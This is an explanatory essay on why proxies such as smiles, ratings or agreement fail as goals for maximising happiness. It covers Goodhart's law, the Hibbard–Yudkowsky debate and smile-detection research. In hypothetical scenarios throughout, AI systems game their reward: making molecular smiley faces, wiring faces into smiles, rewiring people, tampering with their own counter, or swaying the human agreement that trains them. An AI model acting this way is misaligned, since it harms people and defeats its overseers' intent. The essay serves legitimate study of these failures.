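# Proxy objectives for human happiness and satisfaction: why a measure that detects a state fails as a goal to maximise

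## The target, the indicator and the optimiser

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people give a system to maximise in place of something they want and cannot measure directly. When they want a human state such as happiness or satisfaction, the proxy is usually an outward sign of it, like a smile, a rating or a heart tapped under a message. Examples range from a 2001 proposal for a superintelligent machine to the chatbots that companies were training on user feedback in 2025. The main problem is that a sign can be good evidence of a state and still be a bad thing to maximise.

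A machine might be given the instruction "make people smile", presumably because the writer of the instruction wants people to be happy. Happiness is the *target state*, the human condition that the writer wants to bring about. A smile is an *indicator*, an observable sign that usually accompanies the target state. The *detector* is whatever determines whether a smile has occurred, either a person watching or a program that takes in camera images and outputs yes or no. The *proxy objective* is the number that the machine actually maximises, such as the count of detected smiles per day.

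A more accurate detector would not solve the problem. Better engineering can make mistakes about whether a face is smiling rare, but an unhappy person can also smile. A machine with a flawless smile detector would still be maximising smiles rather than happiness.

The difference between the target and the indicator matters more under greater *optimisation pressure*, which is how far a system searches or trains for higher values of the proxy objective. A program that counts smiles to pick the funnier of two jokes applies very little pressure, while one that searches every action open to it for the highest smile count applies a great deal.

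### Where smiles come from

The causes form a chain. An event, such as a friend's arrival or a funny joke, makes someone happy, which makes them smile. A camera captures the smile, the detector outputs "smile", and a counter goes up by one.

event → happiness → smile → camera image → detector's verdict → count

Other causes can affect each step in the chain. People smile out of politeness or embarrassment, because a photographer asked them to, or because the job demands it. A poster of a smiling face can fill the camera's view when nobody is there. A software fault alone can raise the count.

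Detection works from effect to cause. An observer sees the verdict, infers a smile, and from the smile infers happiness. This inference is sound as long as happiness is the usual reason people in that place smile. Maximisation can use anything that raises the count, whether or not it involves happiness. It also changes the mix of causes on which the observer was relying, and once enough smiles have other causes, a smile carries no information about happiness.

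So the machine can raise its count of detected smiles in at least five ways:

1. Make people happy, so that they smile.
2. Produce smiles without happiness, for instance by paying people to smile.
3. Show the detector something that it mistakes for a smile, such as the poster.
4. Alter the detector or its record, by retuning the program until it accepts a neutral face or by writing a larger number into the counter.
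5. Change people so that they smile at less.

How a machine maximises a count of smiles depends on the actions available to it and the resources each one takes. If it can only choose between jokes, it will mostly make people happy, though it may also get a few nervous laughs. If it has a budget, it can pay people to smile. If it has write access to its own counter, it can raise the count without involving people at all.

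The remedies differ as well. A more accurate detector stops the poster trick but not paid smiles, because those are real smiles. Securing the counter protects the record but leaves every earlier step open to manipulation.

Unlike the others, changing people is not clearly a failure. Someone who has learned to take pleasure in small things needs less to make them smile, and may be happier. It is harder to call the change a success when a drug has dulled someone's worries, or years of disappointment have lowered their expectations. The counter shows the same number in all three cases. Even a perfect reading of mood might not distinguish them, and that would be a problem with the target rather than the measurement.

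### Why happiness is harder to aim at than a temperature

A thermostat also relies on an indicator, and a lit match under its sensor will produce a false reading of the room's temperature. But physicists agree about what temperature is, and a second thermometer across the room will reveal the error. Happiness and satisfaction have neither an agreed definition nor a comparable independent check.

Happiness and satisfaction have several parts. The OECD (2025) guidelines on measuring subjective well-being separate affect (feelings and emotional states), life evaluation (a reflective judgement, such as satisfaction with one's life) and eudaimonia (a sense of worth, meaning and purpose). These parts can move in different directions. A new parent at four in the morning may feel dreadful but still rate their life very highly. A smile is at best an indicator of momentary feeling. A star rating is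 closer to a judgement, but usually of one taxi ride or one reply rather than of a life.

A further part is endorsement on reflection, which means that a person would still stand by their feeling or judgement if they knew how it had come about. Surveys of feeling and satisfaction do not capture this directly. Someone who has just received a compliment may feel good and sincerely report being satisfied, but no longer stand by either the feeling or the report after learning that everybody gets the same compliment.

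People also disagree about how much weight each part should get, and even about what to measure. Close to 90% of OECD member states collect data on life satisfaction in national household surveys and have converged on a standard question, but approaches to measuring affect and eudaimonia still differ. The OECD's earlier advice on eudaimonia was tentative because researchers had not agreed on the concept. A later OECD working paper, *Measuring eudaimonic components of subjective well-being*, surveyed competing theories and proposed twelve elements to measure, four of them as a core set. This evidence concerns survey practice and doesn't establish which part matters most. An engineer who needs a single number still has to decide, and choosing one indicator gives one part all the weight.

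Finally, happiness and satisfaction are *reflexive targets*, states that depend partly on the person's own view of them and can change because someone measures or pursues them. Unlike a room's temperature, a person's satisfaction with their life is partly an opinion, so a system can raise it by improving the life or by influencing the opinion. Asking about satisfaction may also change it. The OECD's guidance covers the phrasing and placement of survey questions, which would have little point if these didn't affect people's answers. This shows only that the reports are sensitive to how people are asked, not that the state itself changes, but that sensitivity is enough to cause problems for a system that maximises the reports.

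### Goodhart's law

Economists ran into a version of this problem with money. In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by using a measure of the quantity of money as an intermediate target, as Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, recounts in *Goodhart's law* (2018). Each country tended to pick the measure that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target.

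Goodhart put the observation into a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The bibliography of the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies the paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. A statistical regularity, he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as "a humorous, throwaway line" and says that it rested on limited empirical observation, without deeper analysis. The "law" therefore describes a tendency, without specifying how fast or how far a regularity will collapse.

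Goodhart's explanation was about people's incentives. When the authorities change how they control something, the people being controlled have a reason to adjust their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities also have a reason to report success, and may ignore manipulation they notice.

The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), describes audit as having "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits", which is close to calling a university a reflexive target. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, reports research in which academics and managers optimised teaching indicators and responded strategically to student satisfaction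 systems. Some of them did so defensively, to survive in a demanding workplace, so not all gaming should be treated as cheating.

Strathern's version is shorter than Goodhart's, but it leaves out "tend to" and the mention of pressure. The pressure matters because a measure that people pursue gently can stay informative for a long time, and pursuing it can do good before it does harm. *Over-optimisation* means pursuing a proxy objective past the point where the target state stops improving and begins to worsen, while the proxy objective still rises. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chatbots from human judgements, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model has become better at the proxy objective, even on new examples, but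 the proxy objective was never quite the right thing to improve.

### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They use G for the goal and M for the metric that stands in for it, and examine why optimising for M stops achieving G in each case.

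*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imperfect metric. Let M = G + noise. Selecting cases with a high M favours both high G and noise that happens to be high, so G will usually turn out lower than M suggested. A company that identifies its hundred happiest customers by counting detected smiles will also pick people who smile easily. If happiness and noise are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with equal variance, then on average half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean is noise. Some of what Goodhart saw may have been regressional, since the monetary measure with the steadiest record probably owed some of that record to luck.

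This is the mildest of the four. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, calls it seemingly the easiest to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the metric is can discount high scores accordingly. The highest-scoring option is normally still the best choice, but this depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes. M and G then become negatively correlated among the top values of M, so selecting harder makes the outcome worse.

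*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values at which nobody has checked the relationship between indicator and target. Over an ordinary day, more smiling may well go with more happiness, but someone who smiles through every waking minute is more likely to have a muscular disorder than to be the happiest person alive. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. The rule may have been a simplification that was accurate enough in the range people had observed, or the relationship itself may change beyond some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* considers this kind harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the relationship can change sharply, with no sign of the change in evidence from the normal range.

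*Causal* Goodhart arises from intervening on a metric rather than selecting by it. Someone who looks for people who smile a lot will probably find happier people, but a machine that tells people to smile for a photograph gets more smiles without making anyone happier. In the simplest case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the person in charge sets the metric directly, as when a teacher changes students' grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less obvious example involving reward models, programs that learn from human judgements to score a system's outputs during training. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and training a system to score well on it then produces longer answers that are no better.

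*Adversarial* Goodhart requires somebody else with their own goals. If a café gives a free drink to anyone who smiles at its camera, people will soon smile to get the drink, and the number of smiles will no longer be a good measure of how happy customers are. This kind is the closest to Goodhart's own explanation and to Campbell's law, the psychologist Donald Campbell's warning that social indicators tend to become corrupted once people base decisions on them.

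Manheim and Garrabrant do not claim that their four categories are tidy. The categories often occur together, and they do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind hardly belongs, since the name suggests things going unexpectedly wrong and an imperfect metric is bound to be off by some amount, though it concedes that the size of the error can still surprise people. The objection seems fair as a point about names, but it changes little for a designer, because the regressional loss occurs whatever it is called and the other three kinds add to it.

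In the adversarial kind, the adversary can be people, such as the café's customers, or the system in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies the term to the second case, when the system actively manipulates its own proxy objective. According to the paper, the models in its 2022 experiments were not powerful enough to do this, but it was entirely plausible that later ones would be, and the regularities it measured might then break down.

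## Smiles as the goal of a superintelligent machine: Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

Bill Hibbard, a visualisation specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves within about a hundred years. He thought that such machines must love all humans. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected the best-known alternative, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because laws are ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He based his own design on how machines learn. A learning system needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, as hunger and pain do in animals, and its designers can choose those values.

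In Hibbard's design, engineers first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire what those machines have learned into a much more intelligent machine, so that signs of happiness reinforce its behaviour and signs of unhappiness discourage it. This machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and measures such as health and wealth, and its values would include those predictions. The target state is happiness, the indicator is a set of expressions, and the detector is the trained recogniser. The recogniser's output is the proxy objective, and a superintelligent machine would optimise for it more strongly than anything that exists today could.

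Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He preferred that it act like a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where a child needs it. He also wanted the machine to have no interests of its own. These precautions deal with how to add up happiness across people and whose happiness counts, but they depend on the machine already being able to tell who is happy.

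### Tiny molecular smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought that Hibbard's design would destroy the world if anyone built it. His earlier paper, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had used a similar example, in which an AI trained on "making humans smile" covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In 2006 he circulated a draft book chapter that named Hibbard and extended the example to the galaxy. If engineers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, it might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. A machine that could rearrange matter would then have a very easy way to get the classification "smile", by making as many molecule-sized pictures as the galaxy has material for.

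In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario drama rather than truth. He thought it contradicted itself, because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. He had made the point more constructively in a mailing-list message of 5 June 2006. By the time anyone can build a superintelligence, he wrote, they will also be able to build a system that recognises human expressions more accurately than any person, and tiny pictures will certainly not fool it.

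Yudkowsky replied the next day. He thought Hibbard was picturing a clever machine that reviews its code and rejects it if the result would be silly. Yudkowsky argued that there is no separate machine to do the reviewing, because "The AI *is* the code." The smiley faces seem stupid only compared with what the programmers had hoped for, and a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same examples, could draw the same boundary. Training also cannot correct this early on, because a young machine cannot make molecular smiley faces and its trainers never get the chance to mark one as a mistake. Once it can make them, their huge number far outweighs the trainers' frowns.

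Yudkowsky also distinguished discriminating between pictures from classifying them, which Hibbard had conflated. A program can discriminate between two pictures just by comparing their pixels. To classify them, it has to put each picture in the group that a person intended, and the pixels contain no record of that intention.

### What a set of labels leaves open

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) developed this distinction into a general argument about learning from examples. It began with a story that Yudkowsky had come across in several versions but never traced to a source. Army researchers have 200 photographs, half of camouflaged tanks among trees and half of trees alone. They train a network on 100 and test it on the other 100, and it classifies every one correctly. The Pentagon then finds that it does no better than chance. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy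 days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The test photographs couldn't reveal this because they came from the same days.

The argument starts by counting the possible concepts of "smile". A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels. Each pixel is either black or white, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits. A concept of "smile" classifies each of these images as a smile or a non-smile, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts.

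Each newly labelled image rules out the half of the remaining concepts that misclassify it. A million labels therefore reduce the exponent in the number of concepts from 2^65536 to 2^65536 minus a million, a negligible change.

In a much smaller case, an image of three pixels has 8 possible versions, and there are 2^8 = 256 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels five of the versions, 2^3 = 8 ways of sorting still fit. Half of those eight count any given unlabelled version as a smile, and half don't, so the labels alone give no information about an unlabelled image. A learner can go beyond its examples only because of its *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to settle on some concepts, such as simpler ones, rather than others.

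Yudkowsky illustrated the gap with two batches of data. The machine trains on the first batch, which is labelled, and encounters the second after it has become superintelligent. The table shows two concepts it might have learned.

| Items | Label in training | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch: 3 smiles | smile | smile | smile |
| First batch: 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat, a car | not a smile | not a smile | not a smile |
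| Second batch: 1 new smile | none | smile | smile |
| Second batch: 2 frowns, 2 cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | none | not a smile | not a smile |
| Second batch: 2 molecular smiley faces | none | not a smile | smile |

Hibbard wants concept A, but both concepts fit all eleven training labels, as do all the other 2^11 = 2,048 possible ways of sorting the eleven new items. The correct one depends on what people want, but the machine learns whichever one its inductive bias favours.

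Most people would say at once that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile. Yudkowsky thought they find this obvious because they know what the concept is for and don't want a machine that makes such things. Someone sorting paintings, though, would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. What counts as a smile depends on people's purposes, and labels on ordinary photographs never test most of those purposes.

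His other example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not work out from them whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case did not affect who was labelled "living".

The same count applies to cats, yet programs learn to recognise cats in photographs that nobody has labelled. Yudkowsky accepted that inductive bias almost entirely determines which concept a program learns, so the argument shows only that labels don't guarantee the intended one. Whether a particular program learns it has to be tested by experiment. The gap still matters more for Hibbard's machine than for a program that sorts photographs, because two concepts can match on every photograph ever taken but differ on objects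 that nobody has made yet. A machine searching for the easiest way to get the verdict "smile" could choose any of those objects, which makes this a case of extremal Goodhart.

### A perfect smile classifier

Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposed that Hibbard had succeeded in giving the machine a concept that covers exactly the human facial expressions he would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. But once it has its own nanotechnology, Yudkowsky wrote, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing".

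This argument is separate from the one about smiley faces. The molecular pictures result from a classification error, because the machine's concept of a smile includes things that are not smiles. The wired faces are human faces that really are smiling, but happiness no longer causes the smiles. Hibbard's promise of superhuman recognition is therefore a reasonable answer to the molecular pictures, if it can be kept, but it does not address the wired faces.

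Hibbard could have replied that he had asked for a machine that recognises happiness, and that smiles were only part of the evidence. If a machine wired someone's face into a smile, the victim's voice, body language and forecast health would presumably be evidence against happiness. But the same argument applies to any list of outward signs, since a sufficiently capable machine could produce those too.

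Suppose the recogniser detects happiness itself and never makes a mistake. Faking the signs would then achieve nothing, but the machine could still change the people, which is the last of the five ways to raise a count of smiles. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of Yudkowsky's institute, described a machine that finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes this passage and rejects it. If those people really are happy, the recogniser has worked perfectly, so the objection has to be that people wanted other things besides happiness.

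### Human agreement as a second signal

In a 2006 message, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky was criticising a design that Hibbard had already replaced. He quoted his 2004 paper, in which he had given up the hard-wired recogniser. He thought it safer for the recogniser to keep learning, because the world changes and intelligent machines would make it change faster. He proposed two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises as human. The second learns how to act, and is reinforced by the happiness that the first recognises. He compared this to the way people keep learning to read one another's expressions.

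The change does help with the problem of finite labels. When something turns up that no training example covered, people can say that it isn't a smile, which changes the definition. A human trainer can correct concept B after the first molecular smiley face, as long as the machine still depends on the trainer's answer.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions. Agreement is also an observable sign that the machine must detect, so his objection to smiles applies to it too. During the exchange he gave the example of tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!". In *Magical Categories* the machine mass-produces things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

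Hibbard's message of 15 June 2006 gave his fullest defence. He argued that people depend on a consensus about categories, and that this consensus is good enough for them to know what they mean. He expected a sufficiently intelligent machine, rewarded for agreeing with people, to learn to classify as they do, and people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He conceded that some cases are ambiguous. He also listed conditions for a fair test of his ideas. The machine should score the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people. It should also weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness and model what makes each person happy over the long term. Yudkowsky dismissed the conditions as rearranging deck chairs.

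Hibbard's position is stronger than the hydrogen atoms example suggests. A machine with a good model of people would know what they agree about, and he was right that nobody had proved it must get "human" wrong. But his design has a weakness even if the machine identifies both people and agreement flawlessly. The machine is rewarded for acting in ways that make the recogniser report more happiness, and people's agreement shapes the recogniser, so the machine gains from influencing what people agree to, by persuasion or by worse means. It also has some influence over whose agreement counts, because the agreement comes from whoever it currently recognises as human.

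### Too stupid to be dangerous?

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, took Hibbard's side some years later. He called the machine in Yudkowsky's story the "Smiley Tiling Berserker" and thought it incoherent. He argued that a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be wrong and that it sometimes has to cut a line of reasoning short. When everybody around it protests that a plan is monstrous, it has overwhelming evidence of a mistake. The machine would carry on only if it had what Loosemore called a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", a rule that its own conclusions are beyond question. A machine that ignored evidence in this way would presumably have done so throughout its development, and so would never have become intelligent enough to threaten anyone.

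Loosemore also argued that programmers can solve the problem simply by adding checking code, which stops the machine and consults them whenever its plan seems to differ from what they intended. Yudkowsky had agreed in 2011 that something like this would be an extremely good idea. He added that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them. In his view, Yudkowsky had implicitly ranked efficiency above every other consideration, and a designer could rank it lower.

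Yudkowsky and Loosemore seem to be discussing different machines. If a machine maximises satisfaction with the code, that satisfaction is another proxy objective, and Yudkowsky's warning applies. Loosemore is right that the warning doesn't automatically apply to a rule that the machine must ask first and accept a refusal, because such a rule isn't something to maximise. The designer still has to specify what counts as asking and which plans need permission.

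Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered an earlier version of the charge of stupidity in 2013. He accepted that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, perhaps better than they did. But he argued that this understanding is separate from the machine's goal, which the programmers have to write while the machine is still too simple to understand them. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes the central passage, in which the programmers' imperfect understanding still determines the machine's actions long after the machine has come to understand human values. Telling it to adopt better values once it is clever enough doesn't help, because that instruction also has to be coded in terms the simple machine can already apply.

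Yudkowsky made the same point to general readers in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), writing that "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted". A reader's comment under Loosemore's essay gave an example in which programmers write code to maximise a quantity called B001 when they would have preferred B002. A superintelligent machine might well discover this, but it would have no reason to switch, because the discovery doesn't help it to maximise B001.

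Loosemore's argument is strongest when the machine's goal is a sentence such as "make people happy". The machine then has to work out what the sentence means, and an interpretation that horrifies everyone who uses the language is a mistake. But Hibbard's original machine has no sentence to interpret. Its goal is to maximise the output of a fixed recogniser, and the plan to wire people's faces would raise that output. If the machine knew it could be wrong, it would double-check that the plan produces smiles.

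Loosemore would probably not have accepted a machine with a single explicit goal as the right starting point. He favoured designs in which behaviour comes from a very large number of weak constraints, with no explicit calculation of utility. He observed that about seven billion people were already intelligences of this kind. Nobody had built an artificial one, so he could not show that it would be safe.

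### Whether language models weaken the objection

For most of this dispute, no machine could follow an ordinary conversation about what people want. That changed with large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict and produce it, especially OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. People could now describe a situation in plain English and get a sensible opinion about whether it was good or bad.

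Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, criticised arguing from the number of possibilities. Yudkowsky had described the space of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope replied that real data almost always cluster in a very small part of the space that contains them, and he expected the same of the minds that people are likely to build. One of his examples was an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers, which researchers had trained by varying only 40. Pope was discussing minds, but his reply also applies to concepts. Nearly all of the 2^(2^65536) ways to sort images are patternless, and no practical learning method would produce them. The much narrower question that remains is whether it would produce concept A or concept B.

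Hibbard assumed that reinforcing a machine with signs of happiness would make it want people to be happy. Pope and Yudkowsky both doubted that training a system on an objective gives it the goal of maximising that objective. In the podcast interview that Pope was answering, Yudkowsky said that optimising for one thing on the outside produces a different thing on the inside. He found this alarming, and guessed that a system trained hard to predict people might come to like tiny, easily predicted imitations of them. Pope saw no reason to expect a goal of that kind. He compared GPT models to water, which settles where its gravitational energy is lowest but doesn't look for creative ways to get lower, such as digging out the lakebed. GPT models predict text, he wrote, without wanting to. If he is right, a machine trained with smiles as a reward need not become a maximiser of smiles. But a system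 designed to search explicitly for actions with a high predicted score would still have the smile problem in full.

Yudkowsky's scenario seems to demand a recogniser that nothing can fool, and Pope's third argument was that this standard is too high. Any person, however moral, would act badly under some extreme of pain or exhaustion, and people sensibly avoid such extremes. An AI could likewise avoid inputs that would corrupt its values. This is a good reply for a system that has come to value people's happiness and treats its recogniser as fallible, but it doesn't apply to Hibbard's 2001 machine, which has nothing to protect except its recogniser's output.

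Barnett made a narrower claim about what Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected. He separated three achievements:

- An AI may understand human values, in the sense that it can predict what people would approve of.
- People may have an explicit function that tells them how good any outcome is, and that they can consult whenever they like.
- An AI may be motivated to act on that function.

Barnett agreed that MIRI's researchers had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them. But he argued that the researchers had also expected a function specifying those values to be hard to obtain, and that GPT-4 was close to providing one, at least in text, that was about as reliable as an average person.

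*Magical Categories* gives his reading some support. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data can fully specify. He also mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from the results of games against itself, although it also searched through possible moves as it played. Networks have turned out to be better at learning the intended category than a reader of the essay would expect.

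MIRI's side replied that the hard part had always been making the AI care about what humans value. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, recalled people arguing that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they valued. He thought most of the difficulty lay in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a genie parable that Barnett had used as evidence. He wrote that the parable was only about the complexity of what has to get inside the AI, and that a perfect external judge of outcomes would not reduce that complexity. One reader who reviewed Barnett's post found this account of the original parable implausible. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would be so good at language so early, before it could match people in science generally.

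Language models weaken the argument from underdetermined concepts, since a model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing can apply "smile" or "happy" sensibly to many cases that nobody labelled, including the molecular smiley face. They don't affect the perfect-classifier argument, which already assumes that the classifier works. A model that judges outcomes better than a smile counter does would reject the wired faces. But Barnett's standard is agreement with an average person, and people judge outcomes they can picture. Sensible answers to ordinary ethical questions provide little evidence about how such a model would perform when a powerful optimiser searches for whatever it scores highest. Barnett thought that demanding more than human-level judgement was unreasonable, and inconsistent with what Yudkowsky had originally asked for.

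A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated the point in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, people who worried about AI had expected that a system given a precise goal would pursue it to a literal and disastrous extreme. The language models of 2024, he wrote, usually did what their users meant. That is evidence against picturing those models as literal-minded genies. It is weaker evidence about a system trained hard to maximise a number, which is the kind Hibbard proposed.

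The argument was still going in November 2025, when Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They complained that it relied on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with lengthy parables and analogies, instead of evidence. The same complaint applies to the molecular smiley faces and the wired faces, since nobody can run the experiments. Posed photographs do illustrate the point behind the wired faces, because people can smile for a camera without being happy.

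## What a smile detector measures, and a drawing program trained on one

Ordinary smiles, unlike Hibbard's machine, can be studied. Researchers have counted how often people smile when they are happy and when they aren't, and have trained a small drawing program on people's smiles, with good results.

### From a face to a feeling

A smile detector measures the movement of facial muscles. Psychologists often describe expressions with the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks them into numbered movements. Movement 12 pulls up the corners of the mouth, and movement 6 raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin beside the eyes. Psychologists call a smile with both movements a Duchenne smile, and many have taken it as the sign of real happiness.

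Software now does much of this coding. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that programs match expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit photographs taken from the front. In a 2017 competition with everyday images, accuracy was below 83%. *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026) compared the commercial program FaceReader with a trained human coder and found acceptable agreement on only 10 of the 25 movements FaceReader scored. The pull on the corners of the mouth was one of the 10, so a smile is among the easier things to detect.

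Inferring happiness from a detected smile is a further step, which Barrett and colleagues call a *reverse inference*. They write it as P(happiness | smile), the probability that a smiling person is happy. It depends on how consistently people smile when they are happy (reliability) and how rarely they smile when they are not (specificity). Better software improves neither, because both describe how people behave.

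To study how smiles relate to happiness, researchers have to know who is happy. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or brain measure that identifies an emotion consistently from study to study. Most experiments therefore rely on what people say they feel, or on the experimenter's judgement that a film clip is funny, so studies of smiles and happiness compare one indicator with another.

### How often smiles and happiness coincide

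Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on six emotions, including happiness. They concluded that people smile when happy more often than chance, but not consistently or distinctively enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. One analysis they drew on combined 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the predicted expression in 19% of emotional episodes. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

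*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 when counting only complete expressions and 0.23 when also counting partial ones. The average correlation was 0.30. These averages cover anger, fear and other emotions as well as happiness, so they are not smile rates.

In *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals* (2023), Witkower, Rule and Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. They also objected that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement and studies that compared different moments in the same person's experience, which they argued would have made the association stronger.

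Both sides can be right, because they use the correlation to answer different questions. A correlation of 0.30 across dozens of studies is good evidence that feelings and faces are connected. But its square is 0.09, so differences in reported emotion account for only about 9% of the variation in expression. That helps very little when a program has to decide whether a particular person is happy now.

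Amusement should be treated separately, as Witkower and colleagues wanted, because its link to smiling is much stronger than that of other pleasant feelings. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reviewed laboratory experiments and found that a single joke made 57% of people smile on average, and an unexpected funny event made 90% smile or laugh. In seven studies that followed the same people from one funny moment to the next, the average correlation between amusement and smiling ranged from 0.56 to 0.73. By contrast, when people rated how pleasant pictures were, the correlation between their ratings and activity in the smiling muscle was 0.36 for women and 0.04 for men. When people imagined happy scenes, the correlation was 0.19.

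So a smile counter is fairly good at showing which of two jokes is funnier, but poor at showing who is content. Face-reading software can still show high agreement with people's own reports in a particular setting. Researchers working with MetaTutor, a computer tutor, compared the software's output with students' reports, and *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* gives 84% agreement for happiness but only 7.14% for surprise. The high rate for happiness does not show how well the same software would do with a different group or task.

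Manokara and colleagues asked 163 Dutch speakers, each alone with a camera, to talk about times when they had felt 22 positive emotions. Smiling was a distinguishing feature of only eight, among them amusement, elation and tenderness. It did not distinguish gratitude, hope or pride from the rest. People smiled in 89% of the clips about amusement, which was 21% above the usual rate, so they must have smiled in nearly three-quarters of all the clips. The participants had chosen the few seconds in which they thought they were most expressive, which probably raised every rate. Smiling was common when people talked about positive emotions, but it was weak evidence of which one they had felt.

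People also smile when nothing good is happening. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo winners, in which only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' reported happiness did.

People also smile when they are frustrated. In *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*, Hoque and Picard (2011) recorded people recalling frustrating or delightful situations and acting out the feeling, then recorded people in situations meant to cause the real feelings. According to Alabama Public Radio's *Did you know most people smile when they are frustrated?*, the delightful situation was a video of a cute baby, and the frustrating one was a long form that lost everything when the person pressed "submit". People smiled in both. On his project page, *Exploring Temporal Patterns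 of spontaneous smiles when delighted and frustrated*, Hoque reports that more than 90% of people smiled during the frustrating task.

In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) found that a computer could classify acted expressions much more easily than natural ones, because people acting frustrated seldom smile. A detector trained on actors will therefore look better in testing than it is. The study also found that people were bad at telling frustrated smiles from delighted ones, but a program that used the timing of the smile did better.

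### What the European Union bans

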